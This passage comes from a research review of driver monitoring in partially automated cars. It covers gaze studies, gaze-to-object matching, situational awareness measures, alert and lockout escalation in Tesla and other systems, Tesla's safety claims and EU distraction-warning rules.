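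The second view left little time. A hard stop from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres on a dry road, so a driver who braked without steering had to start within about 1.3 seconds of the obstacle becoming fully visible. Waiting a second to find out whether the car would react used up most of that time. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act. They had seen the obstacle by then, and nothing in their gaze would have led a tracking camera to classify them as inattentive.

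The evidence for expectation has some weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just steered around an obstacle had good reason to report less trust. A safety driver sat in the back, and some participants said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so we can't tell from the experiment how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. Victor and colleagues say they cannot tell how closely the results would match real traffic.

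Looking away was still associated with crashing. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed had looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not.

In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten and colleagues asked whether the behaviour of 54 of the drivers over the whole half hour could have predicted who would crash. As Pipkorn and colleagues summarise it, three patterns were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to reminders, and keeping the eyes unusually fixed on the centre of the road. Looking too little was the most common, seen in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The patterns come from the same drivers whose crashes they are meant to predict, so they need testing on others. But if looking at the road too little and looking at it too much can both be bad signs,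 no simple threshold will separate safe drivers from unsafe ones.

### Seeing without looking

Drivers can also perceive objects they have not looked at, so a system that treats all such objects as unseen will sometimes underestimate what the driver has perceived. In 2019, Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues asked people to watch real driving videos and respond when a vehicle in their lane braked (*Detection of brake lights while distracted*). Participants had to keep their eyes on a task at one of four places on the screen, some of them well away from the road ahead. They could still detect the brake lights wherever the task was, but they responded more slowly when their eyes were off the road. Making the task harder had little effect, so the delay came mainly from where they were looking.

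Brake lights are easy to detect in peripheral vision because they come on suddenly and the participants were waiting for them. A car that has been standing in the lane for several minutes gives no such signal, so a driver reading the centre screen might miss it even if they would notice the car ahead braking.

On real roads, drivers do not look directly at many of the road users around them. Cao and colleagues cite an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues in which drivers' fixations fell within two degrees of 72.8% of the road users relevant to their driving and 27.8% of the others. Drivers probably saw some of the remaining quarter or so of relevant road users in their peripheral vision and missed others, but a record of fixations cannot show which.

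### What thinking about something else does to gaze

Most earlier studies found that cognitive distraction narrows gaze towards the centre of the road, with fewer looks at the mirrors and speedometer. A driver deep in thought can therefore score better than an attentive one on percent road centre, the share of gaze near the middle of the road.

*Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this pattern holds when driving conditions change. Twenty-nine people drove the same simulated route six times, with three levels of traffic and roadworks. In half of the drives, a voice regularly asked them to add a pair of two-digit numbers. They could turn adaptive cruise control on or off but always had to steer. The table gives average results for the motorway part of each drive. The spread is the standard deviation of gaze direction.

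| Condition | Gaze near the road centre | Horizontal spread | Vertical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives without sums | 76.1% | No clear difference | 6.5° |
| Drives with sums | 73.3% | No clear difference | 6.9° |
| Cruise control off | 71.9% | 8.7° | 6.8° |
| Cruise control on | 75.8% | 7.3° | 6.5° |
| Lightest traffic | No clear difference | No clear difference | 6.5° |
| Heaviest traffic, with roadworks | No clear difference | No clear difference | 7.2° |

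Drivers looked at the road centre less in the drives that included sums, which seemed to be the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Halin and colleagues then separated the roughly seven seconds each sum took from the time between sums. While drivers were calculating, their gaze did narrow, to a horizontal spread of about 7 degrees. Between sums it widened to more than 8 degrees, enough to reverse the pattern for the whole drive. Drivers may have been looking around to catch up on the traffic after each sum, though the researchers have not tested this.

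The same distraction can therefore narrow or widen a driver's gaze, depending on when the car measures it. The effect is also small compared with the differences between people. Percent road centre fell by about 3 points in drives that included sums, while individual drivers typically differed from the average by about 13 points. Given one distracted and one undistracted driver chosen at random, a system that picked the lower scorer as the distracted one would be right only about 56% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A car would do better to compare each driver with their own normal pattern.

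A detector would also have to allow for the automation. Turning on cruise control changed percent road centre more than the sums did, although some of that difference may come from the stretches of road on which drivers chose to use it. Automatic steering could also change gaze, because drivers who steer by hand look where they intend to go and their hands follow. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* points out that this link breaks down when the car steers. Halin and colleagues note that an earlier study found gaze was more widely spread in Level 2 driving than in manual driving, the reverse of what they found with cruise control alone. A detector developed with manual drivers could therefore misjudge people supervising a Level 2 system.

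### Matching gaze to objects

*Estimating Driver Field of View in Active Safety Systems* (Ji, Lausch and colleagues, 2026) reports that cars now on sale check whether a driver's eyes are on the road, but their warning systems do not identify what the driver is looking at. To identify it, a car needs a second camera facing the road. Software estimates the driver's gaze direction from the cabin camera and finds the vehicles, people and signs in the road camera's image. It then converts the gaze direction into a point in that image and determines which object is at that point.

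For this conversion, Cao and colleagues fit a separate equation for each driver or recording. It predicts the point the driver is looking at from eight measurements: two gaze angles, three head angles and three head-position coordinates. To fit the equation, they need moments when they already know where the driver was looking.

Identifying the object a driver is looking at is difficult because gaze error at 50 metres can be wider than a traffic lane, so the estimated gaze point often lands beside the object. Cao and colleagues give each nearby object a share of the probability that shrinks with its distance from that point. They multiply this share by a weight for the type of object, because drivers look at people and cars more than at walls or sky. The weight is 1.5 for a person, 1.4 for a car, 1.0 for the road and 0.7 for a building, and it affects the result more when several objects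 are about equally close to the point.

In the laboratory, participants calibrated the system by looking at 25 dots, then looked at highlighted objects on a monitor a metre away. This method identified the right target in 96% of 804 samples. On recordings of 28 people driving on real roads, accuracy fell to 80% across vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights. Cars made up 96% of those targets. The method identified people correctly in 64% of cases and traffic lights in 47%.

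A production car would probably achieve even lower figures. The drivers in the study wore eye-tracking glasses, which ordinary drivers do not. Cao and colleagues used the glasses' data from 30% of the pictures in each recording to calibrate the system and tested it on the rest, so most test pictures were taken within moments of a calibration picture.

The weights can also hide a driver's failure to look at a pedestrian. Suppose a driver is looking at a building and a pedestrian is standing next to it. If distance alone favours the building by 65% to 35%, the weights reverse the decision and the system records a look at the pedestrian. The weights make the method more accurate on average, because drivers tend to look at people, but drivers need warnings about the pedestrians they have not looked at. The road test could not reveal this error, because it left out every picture in which the driver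 was looking at a building, pavement, plants or sky.

Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) did include such pictures in *TransGaze-Object*. They recorded 35 professional drivers in traffic in Kanpur, India, using eye-tracking glasses to establish where each driver was looking. Their neural network receives an image of the driver's face and the position and size of every object that the road camera has detected. It then chooses which object the driver is looking at, or the background, without first calculating a gaze point. On 14,673 pictures of three drivers it had not been trained on, the network was right 59% of the time, compared with 51% when a gaze point calculated by the group's earlier SGAP-Gaze network was matched to objects.

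| What the driver was looking at | Pictures | New network wrong | Gaze-point method wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle, person, sign or light | 9,878 | 41% | 59% |
| Background | 4,795 | 39% | 28% |

The new network is better overall because it less often mistakes a look at an object for a look at the background. But when the driver was looking at the background, it wrongly picked an object more often than the older method did. A car that used it to decide when to give warnings would sometimes fail to warn the driver about a cyclist they had never looked at. Small objects were the hardest to identify, and a pedestrian or a stopped car looks small when the driver still has plenty of time to react.

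Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance systems to carmakers, claims in its marketing that its system can assess whether a driver has noticed a pedestrian or cyclist by comparing the driver's gaze with the view from the road cameras. *Mobileye introduces driver monitoring system* (James, 2025) reports this claim but includes no test results. Ji and colleagues, who tested their two-camera system with 16 people looking at targets in a simulator, describe it more modestly as a foundation for modelling what drivers perceive.

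### Measuring awareness itself

Eye-tracking glasses can show whether a car has identified the right object, but not whether the driver was aware of it. Researchers need an independent measure of awareness to check their estimates of it.

The standard way to test what a driver has perceived is the freeze probe. Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), for aircraft cockpits in the 1980s. The experimenter stops the simulator at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the nearest cyclist was and whether the car behind was catching up. The answers don't rely on gaze data, so they are a fair test of an estimate based on gaze. But each freeze interrupts the drive and yields only a few answers. Those answers also depend on memory, and drivers who expect questions may study the scene more carefully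 than usual. The method also can't be used in real traffic, which can't be frozen.

Zhou, Yang and de Winter used a related method in 2021. Thirty-three people watched driving videos of 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. A machine learning model predicted their scores from eye-tracking data, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual scores. Gaze therefore accounted for about half of the variation in awareness scores. But the model produced a single score for the whole scene, so it could not identify which vehicle the driver had missed.

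In *MAAD* (2021), Gopinath and colleagues estimated how aware people were of each part of a driving scene, using 24.5 hours of gaze recordings from 23 people who watched driving videos. Their model treats people as aware of what they have looked at recently and are likely to remember. The researchers checked the model by having other people watch recordings of the viewers' eye movements and judge what the viewers had been aware of. Those judgements were also based on gaze, so they could not show when a viewer had looked at something without seeing it.

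In 2024, Biswas and colleagues came closer to measuring directly what a driver has perceived. Drivers in a virtual reality simulator pressed buttons when they noticed other road users, and the researchers trained a model to predict this awareness of each object from gaze and the scene. Button presses provide far more data than freezes and can reveal objects that a driver noticed without looking at them. But drivers who have the extra task of reporting every pedestrian will search for pedestrians, and may notice more of them than someone half-watching a car that drives itself.

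The 2026 gaze-matching studies moved to real traffic but returned to the easier question of which object the driver is looking at. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues measured awareness.

### An example with a pedestrian and a cyclist

Suppose a partially automated car is approaching a junction in a town. A pedestrian is about to step off the kerb on the left, and a cyclist is coming from the right. The car has detected both and keeps an awareness score for each, based on how many times the driver has looked at them, for how long and how recently. In this invented rule, each fixation contributes

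a = (1 − e^(−d/0.3)) × e^(−t/5)

where *d* is the length of the fixation and *t* is the time since it ended, both in seconds. The first part increases with a longer look, and the second part decreases as the driver's information gets older. The car combines the fixations by multiplying together the values of 1 − *a* and subtracting the result from 1, so a second look always raises the score. It warns the driver about anyone on a possible collision course whose score is below 0.5.

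| Road user | Fixations | Contribution of each | Awareness score | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.2 s, ended 3 s ago; 0.4 s, ended 1 s ago | 0.27 and 0.60 | 0.71 | No warning |
| Cyclist | None | None | 0 | Warning from the right |

The driver hears one tone, from the cyclist's side. He gets no warning about the pedestrian because he already knows about her. If he doesn't look at her for another three seconds, her score drops to 0.43 and the car warns him about her too.

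*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes a more elaborate warning. A series of markers displayed on the windscreen would lead the driver's eyes from wherever they are, first to anything that affects how to respond and then to the hazard itself. It is still a concept, with no prototype or user tests.

The example depends on the car matching the driver's gaze to the right object. If each match has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is a 16% chance that both matches to the pedestrian are wrong. But errors are often not independent. If the camera is consistently off by a few degrees to the left, the driver could have looked at a parked van both times while the car recorded two looks at the pedestrian.

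The cyclist's score could also be wrong, because the driver may have noticed her in his peripheral vision. The car would then give an unnecessary warning, which is a minor annoyance if it happens rarely. Failing to give a needed warning could be fatal, so a sensible design would withhold a warning only with strong evidence that the driver was aware of the hazard. It would therefore give more warnings than the simplified example suggests.

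### What remains unproved on real roads

None of these studies has checked estimates of awareness against what drivers in real traffic had noticed, or tested whether warnings based on those estimates prevent crashes. Simulator results may not carry over to real traffic, because participants expect hazards. The numbers in the example, such as how quickly awareness fades after a look, would have to come from drivers who have learned not to expect hazards.

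Object-by-object scoring, like a glance limit that adapts to the traffic, works only for hazards that the car has detected. The Ford in San Antonio had not detected the hazard, so this method would not have triggered a warning, however accurately the car tracked the driver's gaze.

Matching gaze to the road could make some mistakes worse. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at a phone above the steering wheel. A system that extended her line of sight into an image of the road might have concluded that she was looking at the stopped car.

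Drivers' expectations are even harder to measure, because two people can look at the same obstacle for the same length of time while one prepares to brake and the other waits for the car to do it. A car that withheld its warning from anyone who had looked at the obstacle would probably not have warned most of the Volvo drivers who crashed. It would be safer to withhold the warning only once the driver had begun to brake or steer.

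## Do alerts and lockouts keep drivers attentive?

When most cars classify a driver as inattentive, they start with a mild reminder and move on to stronger measures if the driver does not respond. These alerts are good at getting drivers to do whatever the car checks for, such as moving the wheel or glancing up, but it is much less certain that drivers then supervise the car any better.

### From a flashing light to a lockout

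Mueller and colleagues followed 14 new Autopilot users who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with a fairly typical sequence of alerts. Autopilot monitored the drivers only through the force they applied to the steering wheel and did not yet use the car's cabin camera.

| Step | What the Model 3 did | What the step is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reminder | Showed a grey icon, a message to turn the wheel slightly and a flashing blue light | Prompts a driver who is already watching and can respond at once |
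| Sound | Turned the icon red, flashed faster and played one tone, then two | Reaches a driver who is not looking at the display |
| Slowing and stopping | Played a continuous tone and slowed down | Makes a crash less severe and pushes a driver who is ignoring the alerts to take over |
| Lockout | Refused to steer for the rest of the drive | Makes long inattention costly, so that the driver avoids it next time |

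Other cars add vibration, which also works on a driver who is looking elsewhere. Carmakers usually begin gently because a sudden alarm is annoying and could startle a driver into swerving or braking hard, but this delays the stronger alerts. The Model 3's silent first step could last about 15 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph covers about 440 metres. A driver reading a phone could easily miss a flashing light on the centre screen for that whole time.

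Most systems keep steering while they slow the car, so that it stays in its lane, and some also call for help. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

The lockout is the only step that acts mainly on future behaviour. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users found ordinary reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts far more. A locked-out driver also has to steer, which requires looking at the road. But many owners misunderstand what a lockout is, and a penalty does little to deter drivers who do not know what caused it.

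### Camera and steering-wheel monitoring on the road

For *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), four researchers from AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four cars along a California toll road at 63 mph with the automation on. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester monitored drivers with infrared cameras, while the Hyundai Santa Fe and Tesla Model 3 monitored them through the steering wheel. Each researcher took both hands off the wheel and looked down at either the bottom of the wheel or the centre console, while a colleague in the passenger seat watched the road. When the car gave an alert, the driver looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds, then started again.

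The cars with cameras gave an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average, about 50 seconds sooner than the other two. The Tesla took 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai took from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference. Low sun on the driver's face modestly delayed the camera alerts when the driver's head was up and only the eyes pointed down.

AAA also calculated that drivers were "engaged" for about five times as much of the time in the cars with cameras. This difference results almost entirely from the alert times, because AAA counted exactly five seconds of engagement after every alert. If an alert comes after 6.5 seconds of looking away, the driver is engaged for 5 seconds in every 11.5, or 43% of the time. If it comes after 57 seconds, the driver is engaged 8% of the time. AAA says that five seconds does not represent how long ordinary drivers look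 up.

The test also compared time limits as much as sensors. The drivers kept their hands off the wheel throughout, which a torque sensor can detect within seconds. Hyundai and Tesla could therefore have matched the cars with cameras more closely just by shortening their timers. Shorter timers would not help with a driver who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel.

The researchers then tried to avoid alerts without using devices. On average, they went more than five minutes between alerts in the steering-based cars and more than two minutes in the camera-based ones. They found the cameras harder to evade, which may deter some people from trying. But the researchers had only a few days to practise, and AAA expects that owners could get better at it over time.

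### Do alerts preserve situational awareness?

AAA measured how soon the cars gave alerts, but not what drivers knew about the traffic. Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues tested drivers' knowledge of the traffic in a motion simulator at the University of Iowa (*Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles*, 2018). The US Department of Transportation and Aisin, which supplied the monitoring camera, helped fund the work.

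Twenty-four people each spent about 40 minutes on a simulated interstate in a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. To distract them, the researchers promised extra pay for answering 100 trivia questions on a tablet. Eight people received a "Look Forward" alert after facing away from the road for 30 seconds. Another eight, the baseline group, received no alerts.

The researchers measured awareness with four freeze probes, in which participants marked where the surrounding vehicles had been. The group with alerts got 80% of the positions right, and the baseline group 73% (*p* = 0.057, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). An improvement of that size is worth having, but both groups knew a good deal less than the percentages suggest. Each position either held a vehicle or did not, so guessing would get about half of them right. The probes also tested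 only whether drivers knew where the vehicles were, not whether they understood what the vehicles were about to do.

The effect on where drivers faced was clearer. The group with alerts faced the centre of the road 35% of the time, compared with 15% in the baseline group. The system's inattention score rose by one point for each second facing away and fell ten times as fast when the driver faced forward, so three seconds of facing the road cancelled thirty seconds of facing away. Drivers could therefore have avoided every alert by facing forward only about 9% of the time. They either did not learn to do this minimum in 40 minutes or did not try to.

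Participants also faced two sudden failures, in which the researchers gradually disturbed the steering on a curve until the automation switched off. Drivers in the alert group put their hands on the wheel sooner and drifted less far from the centre of the lane. They also seemed to start steering sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gaspar and colleagues argue that such alerts matter most in silent failures. Their experiment did not quite test one, because the car sounded a takeover request when the automation switched off.

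The remaining eight participants received no reminders during normal driving. Three seconds before requesting a takeover, the car prompted any who were distracted to look forward. This group did not steer significantly sooner than the baseline group. Drivers usually need more than three seconds to work out what the traffic is doing, which may explain why reminders throughout the drive worked better than one just before the handover. With only eight people in each group, a few unusually quick or slow drivers could have changed any of these results.

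### A month of Autopilot alerts

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 drivers long enough to see what they learned. In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the visual reminder, after about three seconds on average. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the visual reminder, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
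| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a visual reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to stop the alerts before they escalated, but they also triggered 26% more alerts per mile. In the first week, most alerts went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, most went to drivers with both hands off the wheel. Multiplying the alert rates by the percentage of alerts that went to hands-off drivers suggests that these alerts rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

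Drivers also looked away more in the fourth week than in the first. From ten seconds before an alert to ten seconds after it, the share of time they spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by the same amount. After an alert, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

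Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, then two, then one. This suggests that lockouts deter people, but one driver received 12 of the 16. That driver tried to turn Autopilot back on after three of them, once within two seconds. No group drove without alerts or lockouts, so nobody knows whether the same people would have looked away even more without them.

Poor video also limits the results. The researchers could not code where the driver was looking during about a third of the visual reminders and 11 of the 16 lockouts, often because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. The finding that escalations and lockouts fell does not depend on the video, so it is more reliable than the findings about gaze.

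### Why a quick response can mean little

A driver can answer every alert in three seconds and still be distracted for most of a journey. At 65 mph, the fourth-week rate is one alert every 2 minutes 47 seconds. A three-second response takes up less than 2% of that time, and responding quickly is almost no evidence of whether the driver is attentive for the rest of it.

Drivers could also stop the alert without looking at the road. Two-thirds of the time they nudged the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee, and in another 14% of cases they turned a small dial on it. They looked at the road less during a visual reminder (56% of the time) than just before it (77%), because they looked at the screen where the reminder appeared. Afterwards they went back to roughly what they had been doing.

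Drivers learn to work around alerts more easily when the timing is regular. A driver who finds that the car tolerates a certain period without steering, then shows a silent light for several more seconds, can read a message in that time without penalty. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compares this to training, saying that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do that.

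A camera improves on this, because drivers have to look towards the road to stop the alert. But they can learn to exploit that rule too, for example by glancing up for 0.2 seconds, which is usually enough to reset the Mach-E's timer.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts should start earlier, escalate faster and depend on how the driver has behaved on that trip. For example, after five reminders in ten minutes, the next might start with a sound. This would make short distractions less convenient, although the researchers have yet to test it. It would also annoy attentive drivers who hold the wheel too steadily, unless the car became better at distinguishing them from distracted drivers.

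### Letting the driver share the steering

Alerts come after attention has lapsed. Some designers instead try to give the driver more to do, so that it lapses less often.

Some systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, stop centring the car in its lane as soon as the driver steers. Others, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, leave lane centring on while the driver moves the car within the lane, for example to leave more room beside a lorry. Engineers call this cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly use one of these four systems.

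The owners watched videos showing the view from the driver's seat and said what they would do. On an empty road, owners of both kinds of system gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. When the car was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer right on the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving.

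Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they then have to switch the system on again. Most owners believed their own system was cooperative, whether or not it was, so habit may matter more than drivers' beliefs about the system. Each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that difference is less likely to explain the results. But people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ in other ways from people who buy Cadillacs and Teslas, and the survey recorded what drivers said they would do, which is weaker evidence than observed behavior.

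Shared steering also helps only drivers who have noticed a reason to steer, and neither driver in the fatal Mach-E crashes steered at all.

### Making the car wait for the driver to look

A car could also wait to carry out a manoeuvre until the driver has checked that it is safe. In *Shift the gaze*, Illgner, Miličić and Baumann tested this with 124 BMW employees in a simulator. The car drove itself through a town but needed the driver's confirmation for manoeuvres such as entering a roundabout. Some participants confirmed by pressing the accelerator or a button. For the others, the car went ahead once they had looked in the necessary directions, such as left and straight ahead, provided the way seemed clear.

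The eye tracker recorded 54 of the participants. When they intended to go on, their gaze moved towards the path the car would take. If the car tried to go when they did not intend to, their gaze moved away from that path and towards the possible hazard. A car might therefore use gaze to tell whether a driver who has checked wants to proceed or wait.

The researchers also deliberately made the gaze-based system drive off at one roundabout and one junction when the way was not clear, so drivers had to brake. Half of the participants could brake without switching the automation off. They intervened more often in potentially hazardous situations than the other half, and the difference was greatest with the gaze-based system. This fits the idea that drivers intervene more readily when doing so causes them little inconvenience.

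An experimenter, rather than software, watched in real time for the required looks and triggered each manoeuvre by hand, so the results show how drivers behave with a gaze-monitoring system that works well. The eye tracker was typically off by 5 degrees, so it could tell whether a driver was looking left or right, but not whether they were looking at a particular cyclist.

One advantage of gaze confirmation over an alert is that the driver gains something by looking. But drivers could still learn to perform the looks without taking anything in, and an hour in a simulator is too short to show whether they would. Gaze confirmation would also do little on a long, straight motorway, where the car may go many miles without a manoeuvre to confirm. For example, the San Antonio driver only had to keep going straight.

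### Will drivers put up with the alerts?

Alerts can't keep drivers attentive if drivers turn them off. Subaru's DriverFocus is a useful test of whether drivers accept monitoring, because owners can switch it off and its camera monitors them even when they drive without automation. Cox and colleagues found that 87% of the owners they surveyed had it on for most or all of their drives. Only 4% had switched it off in their settings, mainly because they got too many alerts or found them annoying.

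Among the owners who used the system, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 37% had received a drowsiness alert. Nearly two-thirds thought the system made them safer drivers, and 70% of owners would want it again.

Some of the alerts that owners called false were probably correct. Cox and colleagues found that drivers' misconceptions about what should trigger an alert had distorted their impressions. A driver who thinks that looking at the centre screen for a few seconds is part of driving will see an alert about it as a mistake. Explaining what triggers an alert might reduce complaints without any change to the camera.

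The survey results are encouraging about ordinary drivers, but few of the owners Subaru invited took part, and annoyed owners may have been less likely to reply. Cox and colleagues also note that drivers who get many alerts would probably benefit most. If those drivers are also the most likely to switch the system off, the 4% who do could account for a large share of the risk.

### Tesla's monitoring since the 2023 recall

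Tesla has become stricter with inattentive drivers in some ways and more tolerant in others. Its 2023 recall, which followed NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot crashes, added suspension from automated steering for drivers who repeatedly fail to show they are paying attention, according to Teslarati. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99%) had the new software (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)).

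NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the document that opened the agency's review of the recall, lists 20 crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the software remedy and could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard is least likely to reach the drivers who need it, since someone who wants to look at a phone has no reason to turn it on.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) now uses the cabin camera to check the driver's gaze, in addition to checking the force on the steering wheel. Five violations can lead to a suspension, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

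In December 2025, a Tesla owner asked Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting at the wheel. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Texting while driving is illegal in 49 US states, and the driver remains liable. Tesla's small print still requires active supervision, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*.

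If a car adjusts its limit on distraction to the traffic, it may allow more distraction just when it has failed to detect a stopped vehicle.

### Tesla's case for its system

Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval, argues that the monitoring works and that drivers using FSD stay attentive. The company says the car gives escalating warnings and then makes a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. Its main evidence on attention comes from 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America in late 2025. Only 2.5% of them came within seven seconds after a warning to look at the road or hold the wheel.

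That figure is based on warnings, so lapses that the system missed or tolerated count as attention. If Tesla made the monitoring more lenient, the figure would improve. Even without those lapses, 2.5% is about 13 million lane changes in two months.

Tesla also recorded the gaze of its engineering drivers in Europe before more than 28,000 lane changes. With FSD on, about 92% looked at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen in the five seconds before crossing the line. In manual driving, 91% did so before moving left and 81% before moving right. This is better evidence because it measures gaze directly. But these drivers supervise the car for a living, and a driver looking at the screen isn't checking the road.

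Tesla's cameras detected a third as many fatigue events per mile on highways with FSD on as in manual driving. Tesla argues that FSD leaves drivers fresher because they have less to do, which is plausible on a tiring journey. But drivers may use FSD at different times of day than they drive manually, and the figures leave out drowsy drivers the cameras missed.

Tesla reports that in North America, Teslas with FSD on had 40 to 69% fewer serious collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that it could not account for traffic, weather or time of day, and that the comparisons do not establish cause. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) said that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". Even an accurate figure would combine the effects of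 the automation, the driver and the alerts, so it could not show what the alerts contribute.

### Drivers filmed asleep

In 2026, NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes the drivers as "asleep or otherwise distracted" and reports that drivers in California had received 13 citations. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is on and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

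Forty-three videos cannot show how common this is. Tesla owners drove nearly two billion miles with FSD in 2025, people post the most striking clips, and some may be staged. The videos are more useful as evidence of how the monitoring fails. A sleeping driver cannot respond to a reminder, so the car should work through its warnings and stop. If it keeps driving at speed for long while the driver sleeps, the system has probably not detected the problem, and improving the later steps would not help. Some owners also deliberately defeat the camera, which prevents detection too.

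Tesla has said that drivers using its systems must be "fully attentive" and keep their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the US government in September 2026 whether it had tested Tesla's camera under conditions that interfere with it. He also objected to a message that Tesla had reportedly begun to show drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026)). The message has some merit, because a drowsy person steering by hand can leave the road within seconds. But FSD depends on a driver who can step in, and the car would be offering it to someone less able to do so. Advising the driver to stop and rest would avoid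 both dangers.

### From fewer long glances to fewer crashes

None of the experiments or field studies of alerts counted crashes. Alerts could reduce long glances away from the road without preventing many crashes, because drivers may replace one long glance with several short ones, or look at a hazard and wait for the car to deal with it. The danger may also come mostly from the few drivers who respond least to reminders, like the one with 12 lockouts.

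A randomised trial could settle much of this. Carmakers already change alerts through software updates, so researchers could randomly assign consenting owners of the same model to the current alerts or a stricter version. Nobody would get weaker protection than they have now. The researchers would record gaze, mileage and crashes for at least a year to give drivers time to learn the new rules. They would need to include crashes during manual driving, because drivers tired of strict alerts might switch the automation off and use a phone while steering.

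A trial to test whether stricter alerts prevent serious crashes would have to be very large. Suppose that one serious crash happens every five million miles and that stricter alerts would prevent a fifth of these crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 640 crashes. That would take 3.5 billion miles of driving, which is almost two years of driving by everyone who uses FSD.

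Automatic emergency braking happens much more often, about 31 times per million highway miles with FSD on, according to Tesla. A trial that counted those events instead could detect a reduction of a fifth in about 23 million miles, or a few times that if some drivers account for many of the events. But it would leave out hazards the car never brakes for, as in the two fatal Mach-E crashes. So the researchers would also need to find the moments when a driver braked or swerved late for something the car had missed, and check the cabin video to see where that driver had been looking.

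## What do laws and safety ratings require of driver monitoring?

Carmakers largely choose their own cameras, time limits and alerts unless a law or safety rating gives them a reason to be stricter. The European Union now requires a distraction warning in every new car, and a UN regulation adds rules for cars that steer themselves. The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, so a carmaker can sell a Level 2 car there with a weak monitoring system or none.

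### The EU's distraction warning

The EU's requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (European Commission, 2023). A vehicle type is roughly a model, so carmakers could keep selling existing models without the warning for two more years. The requirement has covered all new cars since July 2026, according to *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026).

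The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). The system must monitor the driver's gaze by day and night, which in practice requires a camera. It must turn on automatically above 20 km/h and combine a visual warning with a sound or vibration. Drivers can switch it off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car. A carmaker may also let it switch off while a Level 2 system is running, as long as that system has its own suitable monitoring.

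Under the EU rule, a look away from the road counts only if it falls in a defined area, which begins 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. A screen 70 centimetres ahead of the driver's eyes must be at least about 40 centimetres below them to be in that area. The area excludes the windscreen and windows, along with a 10-degree margin around them. Carmakers can choose to extend it. A car could therefore meet the rule without counting looks at a phone held in line with the windscreen, as in Philadelphia.

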